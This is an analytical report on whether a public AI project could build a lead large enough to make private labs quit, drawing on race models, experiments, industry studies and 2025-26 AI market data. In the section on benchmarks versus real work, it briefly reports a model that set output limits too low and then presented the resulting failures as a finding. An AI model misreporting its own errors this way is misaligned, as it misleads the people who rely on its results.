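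### Money already spent, and rivals that leave first

The rule counts only money that the follower hasn't yet spent. In the first case in the table, a follower that had already spent half of its $20 billion would have $10 billion left to spend and would collect $15 billion in second place, so no lead would make it quit. If the leader sold at cost, the same prior spending would raise the margin needed to make the follower quit from 10 months to 15. A public project would therefore have most influence just before labs commit money to a new generation of models. Long contracts for chips and data centres weaken that influence, at least where a lab can't resell the capacity.

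The rule also treats the $20 billion as a single decision, but a real lab can spend some of it and then reconsider. Suppose the leader sells at cost and is 12 months ahead. Under the rule, the follower should quit, because its chance of overtaking is 6.8 percent. But if spending the first $5 billion would show whether its approach works, the follower would spend the other $15 billion only if it does. The attempt is then worth about $7.5 billion on average, and the lead margin goes back up to 17.5 months. Labs rarely learn this so clearly so early, so the example probably overstates the effect. Still, the option to stop later is a reason to expect followers to keep going longer than the rule implies.

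The followers also compete with one another for second place. Suppose three labs share $30 billion of business that the public leader doesn't take. Each earns $10 billion and, with the other numbers as in the first case, quits if the project's lead exceeds about 13.5 months. If the project is 15 months ahead, one lab quits. The other two then earn $15 billion each, which raises their threshold to 17.5 months, so they stay. An 18-month lead would make a second lab quit, but the last one would then have the whole $30 billion and would never quit. Getting one lab to leave the frontier may therefore be much easier than getting all of them to leave.

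### When the rival does not maximise profit

A public body might sell a leading product at cost, which a company would rarely do, and economists have modelled research races that include a public firm. In *Regulating Innovative Activity*, Delbono and Denicolò (1991) compare a race between two private firms with one between a private firm and a public firm. When one firm is public, each firm spends less on research and the innovation comes later. Society is still better off, because two private firms competing for a single prize would duplicate too much of each other's work. Ishibashi and Matsumura (2006) study a similar race in *R&D competition between public and private sectors*. The public firm also raises welfare in that race by slowing it, according to Bontems and Vercammen (2006) in *Public regulation of R&D racings*.

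The slowdown comes from the public firm's aims. A private firm gains by beating its rival even if the rival would have made the same discovery a week later. A public firm that cares about everyone's welfare counts a rival's discovery as almost as good as its own, so it has less reason to hurry.

The private firm spends less in Delbono and Denicolò's model, but it can spend more in Bontems and Vercammen's preliminary one. An example calculated from Bontems and Vercammen's equations assumes no subsidies, no benefit to later inventors, no harm from monopoly pricing, and a prize that would give each of two private firms a 57 percent chance of making the invention. If a public firm replaces one of them, the public firm's chance is only 24 percent, while the remaining private firm's rises to 71 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds falls from 82 to 78 percent, because the private firm's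 extra effort only partly offsets the public firm's lower effort.

This falls short of what an advocate of outcompeting private labs would want. Bontems and Vercammen do find that the public firm invests aggressively when later inventors can build on the discovery and a private monopolist's prices would keep many users out. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI. Even then, in their model, a public firm certain to succeed would only halve the private firm's effort, because the private firm would still have an even chance of getting the patent if it also succeeded. But the private firm's expected profit before fixed costs would fall by three quarters. Frontier labs have very large fixed costs, so some might well quit.

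The firms start level in these models, so the results don't show how a long public lead would change the outcome. The models also assume that the public firm doesn't mind if the private one wins, but a project founded on worries about safety might mind. Vickers describes a race in which one player cares only that its rival doesn't win, and finds that this gives that player a strategic advantage. A government willing to spend heavily just to keep a private lab from being first would discourage that lab more than a government that only wanted good models to exist. It might also be more dangerous, since it would have a strong reason to rush whenever a private lab came close.

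### Models of AI races

Models of AI development tend to focus more on how much risk developers take than on when they give up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by taking less care. A team that is well ahead can be careful and still win, while closely matched teams have more reason to take less care. The teams choose how careful to be, but they cannot quit.

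*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, each choosing between racing and a moratorium. The frontrunner's chance of winning depends on its capability advantage and on how uncertain the technology is. With almost no uncertainty, the smallest advantage guarantees victory, but greater uncertainty leaves the laggard a real chance. In the quitting rule, uncertainty likewise increases the lead needed to make a follower quit. If the follower's chance of overtaking halved every eight months of lead instead of every four, each lead margin in the table would double, to about 35, 20 and 12 months. A public project could set its prices exactly right and still have nobody quit, because everyone expects the next breakthrough to change who is ahead.

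The same model also gives the loser a payoff, which can be close to the winner's or far below it. When the two payoffs are close, developers have less reason to race recklessly but more reason to stay in business. Lowering the loser's payoff encourages labs to leave, but it gives any that stay more reason to race recklessly. In the worked example, selling at cost widens the gap between winning and losing from $185 billion to $198 billion. If the payoff for winning also falls to $100 billion, the gap shrinks to $98 billion. A project worried about reckless rivals should therefore try to lower the payoff for winning as well as the payoff for losing.

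*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of a catastrophe may not give a follower another reason to quit. If a disaster would hit every developer equally, whoever caused it, each one faces the same danger whether it or a rival moves first. The danger then doesn't affect its decision, and the fear of being beaten dominates.

The quitting rule stays the same as long as the follower thinks its own choice doesn't affect the risk. If it thinks its participation adds to the risk, the extra expected harm belongs in C. A lab that put this harm at $5 billion would have the same lead margin, about 13 months, as one offered $5 billion in licence income. The more labs there are, the easier it is for each to believe that its own departure wouldn't reduce the risk.

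### Slowing down without making anyone quit

A lead can be useful to a public project even if every follower keeps training. In its discussion of a single Western project, Forethought argues that the further the United States is ahead of China, the less reason it has to race. Speeding up American development now could therefore reduce racing, because it would let the US go more slowly later. Forethought also warns that, even with a longer lead, slowing down at the crucial moment might be politically harder if the government had created the project to beat China.

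How long a leader can stop without losing its lead depends on how the follower has been keeping up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI restraint between two countries, finds that a follower erases a lead faster if it relies little on what spreads from the leader. For example, two followers might both stay 12 months behind while the leader keeps working, but the first makes 40 percent of its progress through its own research and the second 80 percent, with the rest coming from copying. If the leader stops, both have less to copy as they approach its level. If copying shrinks in proportion to the gap, the first takes about 18 months to catch up and the second about 13. Rivals would therefore take longer to catch a paused leader than the length of its lead suggests, especially if they depend on distilling its models.

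The lead that allows a pause can be much shorter than the lead that makes a follower quit. In the worked example with commercial prices, an eight-month lead would cover the six-month pause considered earlier, but the follower would keep training unless the lead reached about 17.5 months.

A planned pause increases the lead a project needs to make the follower quit. Suppose the project sells at cost, so that a lead of about 10 months is enough. If the project is 12 months ahead, the follower should quit. But if the project has promised to pause for six months of safety work, the follower expects to be only six months behind when the pause ends. Its chance of overtaking is then about 18 percent, double the threshold for staying, so it stays. To make the follower quit despite the pause, the project would need a lead of about 16 months.

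Pausing is safer once the follower has quit, if returning is expensive. A lab that had lost its researchers and given up its chips might have to spend $40 billion to start again, compared with $20 billion to continue. If the leader kept selling at cost, the lab would stay out as long as the lead was at least about six months, so a project 12 months ahead could just about take its six-month pause without drawing the lab back in. But a project justified by safety would probably have announced its willingness to pause from the beginning, while the labs were still deciding whether to leave. The lead might also change on its own, particularly if AI systems were doing much of the research.

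## Do followers quit in experiments and in past technology races

Models of research races assume that a follower judges its chances correctly and quits as soon as continuing is no longer worthwhile. Economists have tested this by paying people to race in laboratory experiments, where the researcher sets the prize and the gap between competitors, and by studying races between real firms and scientists. Participants in the experiments give up when they are far behind, but often later than they should. Outside the laboratory, trailing firms have often kept innovating, probably because coming second still earned them something.

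### A race in the laboratory

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested a race based on the model by Fudenberg and colleagues. They matched 94 people in anonymous pairs for ten races each, or 470 races in all. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of experimental money, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. Before choosing, each could see what the other had bought so far.

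The loser won nothing and still paid for the points it had bought. If both players bought points in a round, each also got a free point, which represented what firms learn from one another's research. A player that bought none got no free point, much as a lab that has stopped doing research may struggle to use a rival's discovery.

This race involves no luck. As in the step-by-step race described earlier, a player two or more points behind should quit, and the leader should then buy one point a round until it wins.

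In some pairs the players started level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. But many followers kept buying when they should have stopped, and many leaders spent more than they needed to.

| Gap in points | Followers buying nothing | Followers buying one point | Followers buying two points | Leaders buying two points |
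|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% | 51% |

When followers were five points behind, 65 percent of them bought nothing, and at six points behind, 92 percent bought nothing. Half of them had stopped buying only once the gap reached about four points, twice the theoretical margin.

Even four points may be too low an estimate. A follower who stops buying at two points behind soon falls three behind, then four, and is counted as buying nothing at each gap. The followers at large gaps therefore include many who gave up earlier, and someone four points behind who had not yet given up was probably more likely to keep buying than the table suggests. Players could also skip a round and buy again in the next, so buying nothing in one round did not necessarily mean quitting.

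This persistence cost both sides money. In theory, a pair that starts two points apart wastes nothing, because the follower leaves at once. In the experiment, such pairs lost about 20 percent of their potential combined earnings in long races and 10 percent in short ones. A public project should therefore budget for a longer and more expensive contest than it would face if its rivals quit early.

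### Why players stayed too long

A follower that starts a long race two points behind and buys two points every round will have spent 4 units if it loses. The prize is 20 and second place gets nothing, so under the quitting rule the follower should chase only if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. Players who started behind won outright in no more than about 5 percent of races. That figure includes races in which the follower gave up at once, so those who chased did somewhat better, though probably not well enough to justify the cost.

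However, the cost was only one Canadian dollar. Players who quit also had to sit through the rest of the race, in rounds that took about a minute each, so some may have kept buying out of boredom. A lab deciding whether to spend another $20 billion has better reasons to calculate whether the spending is worthwhile, and its investors will ask to see the calculation.

Experience made a large difference in long races but little in short ones. Half the sessions began with five long races and half with five short ones. In the long races, followers with no earlier practice bought an average of 1.10 points a round, while those who had already played the short races bought 0.59. The practised followers stopped in 69 percent of the cases where they should have, compared with 41 percent for the others.

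The managers of an AI lab will decide only once, or perhaps a few times, whether to abandon frontier training, so in that respect they resemble the players without practice. Their investors may have watched many companies fail, and that experience should help.

Overspending is also common in other kinds of contest experiments, although it is less consistent in contests between two people and in tournaments that reward rank. Players may overspend because they want both the money and the enjoyment of winning. The founder of an AI lab may also want to be first for reasons that have little to do with profit. In the quitting rule, this motive would raise W, the value of overtaking, and so increase the lead needed to make the lab quit.

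Followers also persisted in *Racing with Uncertainty*, the economist Daniel Zizzo's experimental test of Harris and Vickers' multi-stage race. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap grew. Progress depended partly on chance, so a trailing player could always hope for a lucky streak. This fits the theoretical result that uncertainty keeps followers in a race, but the experiment also differed from Kassab and Xie's in other ways.

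These races end when somebody wins, but AI labs sell one generation of models and then start on the next. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) studied races with no fixed end and more than one prize in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*. In theory, small changes in the set-up decide whether the players keep competing or one of them gains a lasting lead and total research falls. In the experiment, the players' behaviour changed much less. A lasting leader emerged in most versions, and players invested most when they were close together. A public project might therefore secure a lasting lead without making its rivals stop.

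Some experimental evidence also supports selling at cost. Kassab and Xie describe a 2018 experiment by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition between products made tied players invest more and trailing players invest less. A trailing firm usually has to catch up before it can take the lead, and catching up is worth less if the two firms then undercut each other. Low public prices might therefore discourage labs that are well behind but make those that have nearly caught up work harder.

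### Trailing firms in the disk-drive industry

Makers of computer disk drives competed for decades to fit more data into the same space. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after he allowed for technical opportunities, shortages of finance, and firms entering and leaving. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many new entrants, as one would expect if it came from rivalry.

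Lerner's results fit a theory by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a leader has less to gain from a new product than a follower does, because the product partly replaces the leader's existing sales. Suppose the leader earns $10 million a year from its best drive, a follower earns $3 million, and a better drive would earn $12 million for whichever firm made it. The leader would gain $2 million a year from making it, and the follower would gain $9 million.

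A public project might not slow down in this way, because it doesn't need to protect its own sales. It could also reduce the follower's $9 million gain by selling at cost. So the disk drive industry is better evidence that trailing firms can stay motivated than of how they would respond to a public leader.

*Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, which covers disk-drive makers worldwide from 1965 to 1998, also finds that the leader in one year was less likely to innovate in the next than the firms just behind it. Firms far behind disappeared more slowly than expected in a winner-take-all race. Differences in strategy explained their survival poorly. The data better fit a process in which each firm's technology improves by a partly random percentage, with somewhat better odds for the leaders.

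A race can look more one-sided than it is when both competitors improve by the same percentage each year. Suppose the leader's drives store 100 units of data and the follower's store 50, and both improve by 40 percent a year. The gap grows from 50 units to 70 after one year and 98 after two, but the follower stays about two years behind. A widening gap therefore doesn't show that the follower has slowed down or is about to quit, which is one reason to measure a capability lead in months.

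*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* finds that disk drive leaders from 1977 to 1997 tended to stay ahead of followers once a generation of products had matured. Small firms sold their own products when they had pioneered a new generation or improved a young one, but in mature generations they licensed their inventions instead.

A private lab might likewise stop trying to match a public project's current models and wait for a new approach. It could also earn money by inventing better training methods and licensing them, without doing any large training runs itself. The lab would then have left frontier training, but it would still help speed up AI development.

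The disk-drive studies follow firms that had real money at stake over many years, which no laboratory experiment can do. But nobody assigned the firms to lead or follow, so those that trailed may have differed from the leader in other ways. Followers could also sell a slightly worse drive at a lower price. If AI customers insist on the best model, trailing AI labs will have less reason to continue than trailing drive makers had.

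### Drug companies and patent races

Drug research looks more like the winner-take-all races of theory, because a patent can keep rivals out. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, used more than 17 years of internal data from ten large drug companies. They could see what each company spent on individual research programmes, so they could compare rivals working in the same area.

Cockburn and Henderson found little sign that companies reacted to one another's spending. Rivals' budgets were only weakly related, and the relationship disappeared once they allowed for scientific opportunities open to everyone. When one company's spending changed unexpectedly, the others' did not change afterwards. Each company's spending on a programme was close to the previous year's, which Cockburn and Henderson take as a sign that changing course is expensive. If AI labs behave similarly, a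 public project that pulled ahead might see no reaction until the labs planned their next large investment.

Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research went well. The companies seem to have learned from one another, whereas in a pure winner-take-all race, a rival's success would leave less for the others to gain. If one company shows that blocking a certain enzyme lowers blood pressure, for example, others can search for a different drug that blocks it. A public AI project's discoveries could help its followers in the same way, even if it never released a model's parameters.

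The data have two important limits here. They cover the search for promising drugs but not the later clinical trials, where firms may compete differently. All ten companies were also large and ran many programmes, so one could drop out of a particular race without closing its laboratories. An AI lab that gave up frontier training would be making a much bigger change. Cockburn and Henderson point out that theories of racing allow so many kinds of behaviour that weak correlations can't rule out strategic motives.

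Winning can also make it easier to stay ahead. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, studied races between firms to patent the same idea, which they found were especially common in information technology. Their method is designed to separate the effect of winning from other differences between the firms. The winners did more follow-on innovation than the losers, and it stayed closer to the subject of the original patent.

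This difference could arise because winners speed up, losers move to other subjects, or both. It also depends on the patent, which gives the winner a legal right to exclude others. A lab that trains the best AI model gets no right to stop rivals from training an equally good one.

### What second place earns in science

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the second-place value for biologists racing to determine protein structures. These scientists must upload a finished structure to a shared database before publishing it, and the database keeps it secret for some months. Hill and Stein used the database to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had independently finished the same work before either result became public.

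Losing teams received 21 percent fewer citations than winners over five years, or 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. In a winner-take-all race, they would have received none. They were 20 percent less likely to publish in a leading journal, but only about 3 percent less likely to publish at all. Since both teams had already finished the work, these differences mostly measure the reward for being first. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from top universities, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

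Second-place papers received fewer citations the longer they trailed the winner's. Those released within a month had no citation penalty, while those released about eight months later received roughly half as many citations as the winner's. The delay may not explain the whole gap, because teams with weaker papers might also take longer to publish them.

Reputation mattered as well. A well-regarded team that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of their combined citations, while a little-known team that beat a well-regarded one received only 46 percent, less than the team it had beaten. Similarly, a new public AI project could build a better model than OpenAI or Anthropic, and many customers might still stay with the name they knew.

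Journals strongly affected how much credit the losers received. Among papers that reached ranked journals, losing papers received 16 percent fewer citations than winning ones, but only 4 percent fewer when both appeared in the same journal. Editors of leading journals seldom accept work that a rival has already published, though *PLoS Biology* considers it on the grounds that "summiting Everest second is still an incredible achievement". Governments have a similar influence over trailing AI labs when choosing suppliers.

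A scientist can cite both papers for free, but a company that pays for the best AI model may see no reason to pay for another. The 44 percent share of citations therefore probably overstates what a close second would earn in a market where customers choose one supplier.

Hill and Stein also looked at teams that learned they had lost before they finished. Compared with teams that had already uploaded their structures, these teams took 1.4 years longer, added more structures to their papers and wrote more about what the protein does. They were also more likely to use a technique that builds on a similar known structure, such as the winner's. In effect, they stopped competing for the original prize and used the winner's work to make something different. A trailing AI lab could do the same by specialising, whether or not it trains its own frontier models.

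Hill and Stein's data can't show how many followers quit at that stage, because teams that abandoned their work before uploading it don't appear in the database.

Followers' expectations may matter more than their actual earnings. The 822 structural biologists in one survey expected a losing paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, almost three times the actual penalty. If a lab underestimated the value of second place by the same proportion, it would expect about $8 billion instead of the $15 billion in the earlier example with commercial prices. It would then quit once the leader was about 12 months ahead, instead of 17.5. But players in the laboratory experiments stayed too long, so it is hard to know which way AI labs would err.

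### Revising the quitting rule

The basic logic of the rule fits the experiments reasonably well. When second place paid nothing and luck played no part, most people stopped once they were far enough behind. But the exact threshold fits badly, because followers became gradually more likely to quit as the gap grew, rather than all quitting at the same point.

Breitmoser and colleagues explain the behaviour in their races by allowing for mistakes. Players sometimes choose the worse option, but less often when the difference in value is large. Suppose that an AI lab that would lose $5 billion by staying quits 73 percent of the time, with the odds changing smoothly as the expected loss changes. In the earlier example where the leader sells at cost, a 12-month lead means an expected loss of about $4.6 billion for each follower. Under the strict rule, every such lab should quit. With mistakes,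 each quits about 71 percent of the time, and the chance that three labs all quit is only 37 percent if they decide independently. A 16-month lead raises the chance that all three quit to 73 percent. A project that needs every rival to leave should therefore aim for a lead well beyond the calculated margin.

The rule also assumed that second place was worth the same however far behind the follower was, which the protein races suggest is wrong. If second place earned a follower $15 billion when it was level with the leader, and that income halved with every eight months it fell behind, the lead margin with commercial prices would fall from 17.5 months to about 11.5.

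The change is greatest for a lab whose second-place income would cover all its costs if it were level with the leader. With a fixed income of $20 billion, no lead could make it quit. If that income halved every eight months, it would quit at a lead of about 12 months. Government contracts that didn't depend on the quality of the lab's models would still keep it going, but ordinary customers might not. Whether a lab quits therefore depends heavily on how far behind it can fall before its customers leave.

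## How long leads last in today's AI market

No AI company today has a lead as long as the ones that made followers quit in the earlier examples with commercial prices. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are probably within three months of each other, and the best open-weight models trail them by three to ten months, depending on the test. Customers also send much of their work to weaker, cheaper models, and many firms stay with their current supplier even when another company's model is better.

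### Who leads, and for how long

In November 2026, two evaluators put different companies first. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields such as law, chip design and biology, but found it poor at software engineering.

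The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scores 150 on it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. The top score had been rising by one to two points a month, so Google was between six weeks and three months behind. In early September, Google's newest model had scored only 157, but it was a Flash model, one of the company's smaller ones, so Google was probably never as far behind as that score suggests.

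The ranking also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an earlier set of Epoch scores in which GPT-6 Astra had 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, but Fable led by three points on software engineering. By October both models' overall scores had risen by two or three points, probably because Epoch had added more test results. That change is as large as the gap between Google and first place.

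The top position on Epoch's index changed hands six times between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Top model | Developer | Release date | Score | Time until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 12 weeks |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3 weeks |
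| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 10 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | – |

Many of these changes are too small to be sure of. Epoch's error range for o3 runs from 144 to 154, and the range for Grok 4 is almost the same, so the two models may have been equally good. A public project that took first place by a point or two would not have a measurable lead.

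Anthropic made none of the models in the table, but it passed OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, according to the earlier Ramp figures. Those businesses were evidently not choosing models by the general index.

### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

The gap is wider between the leading American labs and the developers of open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. The table shows how many months open-weight models trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

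| Date | Tasks | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photographs | About 7 |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| June 2026 | General index, one model | 3.4 |
| May 2026 | General index | 4 (6 on a stricter test) |
| October 2025 | General index | 3 |

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's measurements. The August figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute and was reported by Semafor in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The June figure, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), is based on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap may have widened over the year, but the tasks measured differ too much to be certain.

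For the May figure, Epoch identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that open-weight model. To test this, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index (90 percent confidence interval: 7 to 11). It rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

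The same scores give a longer gap when it is measured by how long a particular model stayed unmatched by open-weight models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The first open-weight model to pass it was apparently Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. On Epoch's stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind at release, because no model had beaten its score until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The eight-month figure is the better guide to how long a public project's best model would stay ahead.

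The eight-month lead, however, is over open-weight developers. If a public project led by as much as today's best lab does, the next private lab would catch up within three months, too soon for the six-month safety pause considered earlier.

These measurements probably understate the gap. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and open-weight developers may do so more than others. *how far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. Labs also hold back some of their strongest models, so the index misses them.

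Developers' own comparisons need even more caution. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks it had chosen itself. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. In a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent, a reader who said they co-wrote *CERN for AI* accused Chinese developers of misreporting their results and said the gap grows when outsiders do the testing. The reader no longer favours a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the frontier labs.

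### Test scores and real work

A model can top a benchmark index and still fall short at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do, such as designing charts, analysing data centres and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and one attempt at each task. The researchers marked the results against the standards they apply to colleagues, so a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65 percent each, although Astra was three points ahead on Epoch's index that month.

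The next round, in November, included the successors of both models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of the six models met the standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real work. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train for them. Real work also includes decisions that benchmarks don't test. For example, in a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failures as a finding about the models.

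Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models had trouble even with the well-defined tasks. In paid work, these models may therefore be further behind than the four to seven months found in most of the tests.

An employer can hand a task over to AI completely only once the results are good enough to use unchecked. Epoch now partly automates making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. A small lead can therefore be very valuable for a short time. If a public model could prepare a company's tax return unaided while the best private model still needed an accountant to correct its work, the public model might win nearly all of that work with a lead of only a few weeks. Once the private model was good enough too, a longer lead would add little in that market.

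### What shortens a lead

Developers that come later save a lot of money. By Epoch's estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the May 2025 version of its R1 model with about an eighth of the computation that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier. The two models have the same index score, 142. Better training methods account for part of such savings, and falling chip prices reduce the cost further.

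A much larger training run doesn't guarantee a long lead either. Epoch's estimates, which it marks as speculative, imply that xAI used seven to eight times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet OpenAI overtook xAI within a month. By the formula applied earlier to MacAskill's plan, a run that much larger should have given xAI a lead of nearly fourteen months. The lead may have been shorter because xAI's methods were worse than OpenAI's.

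Ideas spread even when nobody publishes them. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI didn't publish its training method, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and several soon had their own reasoning models. Researchers who change employers bring more detailed knowledge, including which experiments failed.

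In distillation, a follower sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower then doesn't have to pay experts to write examples, or have its own model find good answers by trial and error. A follower that only imitates will struggle to pass the model it is copying, but it can start its own research from a much better position.

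Distillation is already cheap at commercial prices. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies bill usage), so 100 billion tokens would cost $4 million. That is 0.02 percent of the $20 billion that the follower had to spend in the earlier examples. A follower's decision to distil a public project's model therefore depends on whether the follower can get that many answers, and hardly on whether the project sells at cost or at a profit.

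A public project could make that harder by checking who its customers are, limiting how much each can buy and hiding the model's reasoning. Determined followers could still buy through many small accounts. The limits would also hinder independent researchers, who may need thousands of answers to test whether a model is biased or unsafe. The project could give them separate access, but it would then be choosing who evaluates its model.

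The project could also keep its training methods secret, which would harm open research more. University scientists couldn't build on publicly funded work, and outsiders would find the project's safety claims harder to check. A reasonable compromise might be to publish safety research immediately and training methods after a year. Competitors would then go without the methods for longer than most of today's leads last.

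Keeping staff from leaving for competitors is harder. The project could pay researchers who resign to wait six months before joining a competitor, but that would make it a less attractive employer for the people it most needs. It can do very little about cheaper computing, because chipmakers sell their improvements to everyone. If followers left the market because they were stopped from buying chips, they would have been forced out rather than outcompeted.

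### Whether customers follow the best model

Much of the public evidence on what customers choose comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's data with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter's share of the market at just under 1 percent. OpenRouter's users are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and it makes switching easy, so they probably change models more readily than a bank or a ministry would.

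On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of usage peaked at 50 percent in early 2025. By midyear Google had just over 40 percent, and in late August xAI gained a large share with a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1. The ten most-used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of the same marketplace, that adoption of new models settles within weeks.

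These changes in share mostly didn't come from customers switching companies. When Anthropic released a new model in its Sonnet series, the users came mainly from older Sonnet models. Grok Code Fast 1 grew without an immediate fall in the use of other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that Fradkin and his co-authors also concluded that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of another company's models.

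Shares can change this much without customers switching labs because the market is growing fast. Suppose a lab sells 50 of the 100 units of AI that customers buy in a year. If the market triples and newcomers win all the growth, the lab's share drops to 17 percent, but it still sells 50 units. A public leader could likewise win most of the new demand and leave private labs with enough revenue to keep training models.

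Firms often try a second supplier but less often rely on it. In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent more than 90 percent of their usage to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign of experimenting. A public project could probably get many firms to test its model, but becoming their main supplier would take longer.

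Most usage also goes to models well below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues used a version of the Artificial Analysis index that runs from 0 to 1. The best model scored above 0.7 on it in December 2025. Half of all tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90 percent from models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation.

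The best model can be too expensive or too slow for everyday work. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task when Artificial Analysis tested it, and suggests using such models only where cheaper ones fail. Kan and colleagues also think many tasks aren't worth the price. A public project with a clear capability lead could still win little of the usage if its best model were this slow and expensive.

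### How prices change the contest

The price of a fixed level of capability falls very fast. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* gives a slower fall of around 90 percent in 16 months. At these rates, the price halves about every two and a half months or every five months, respectively. If a follower matched the leader's model eight months later, the market price for that capability would be between a tenth and a third of what it was when the leader introduced it.

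In the revised quitting rule, a follower's second-place income halved for every eight months it fell behind. These prices suggest that the income could fall faster, but lower prices also bring in more customers, and the leading private labs have not had to cut their prices to match the market. Companies with closed models mostly keep a model at its launch price until they replace it. Customers have used falling prices to buy better models. The median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price per token stayed fairly constant. *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a comparison with personal computers and smartphones, which improved enormously while their prices fell only modestly.

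Open-weight models show how well labs can withstand competition on price. More than 20 companies sell access to some of the most popular ones, so prices are probably not far above cost. Open-weight models are about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with the same index score, a figure that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat in a 2026 successor to the earlier paper. Yet their share of OpenRouter usage rose from 25 percent to a peak of 45 percent in August 2025 and was back at 25 percent by December. (The paper's introduction says the share never reached 30 percent.)

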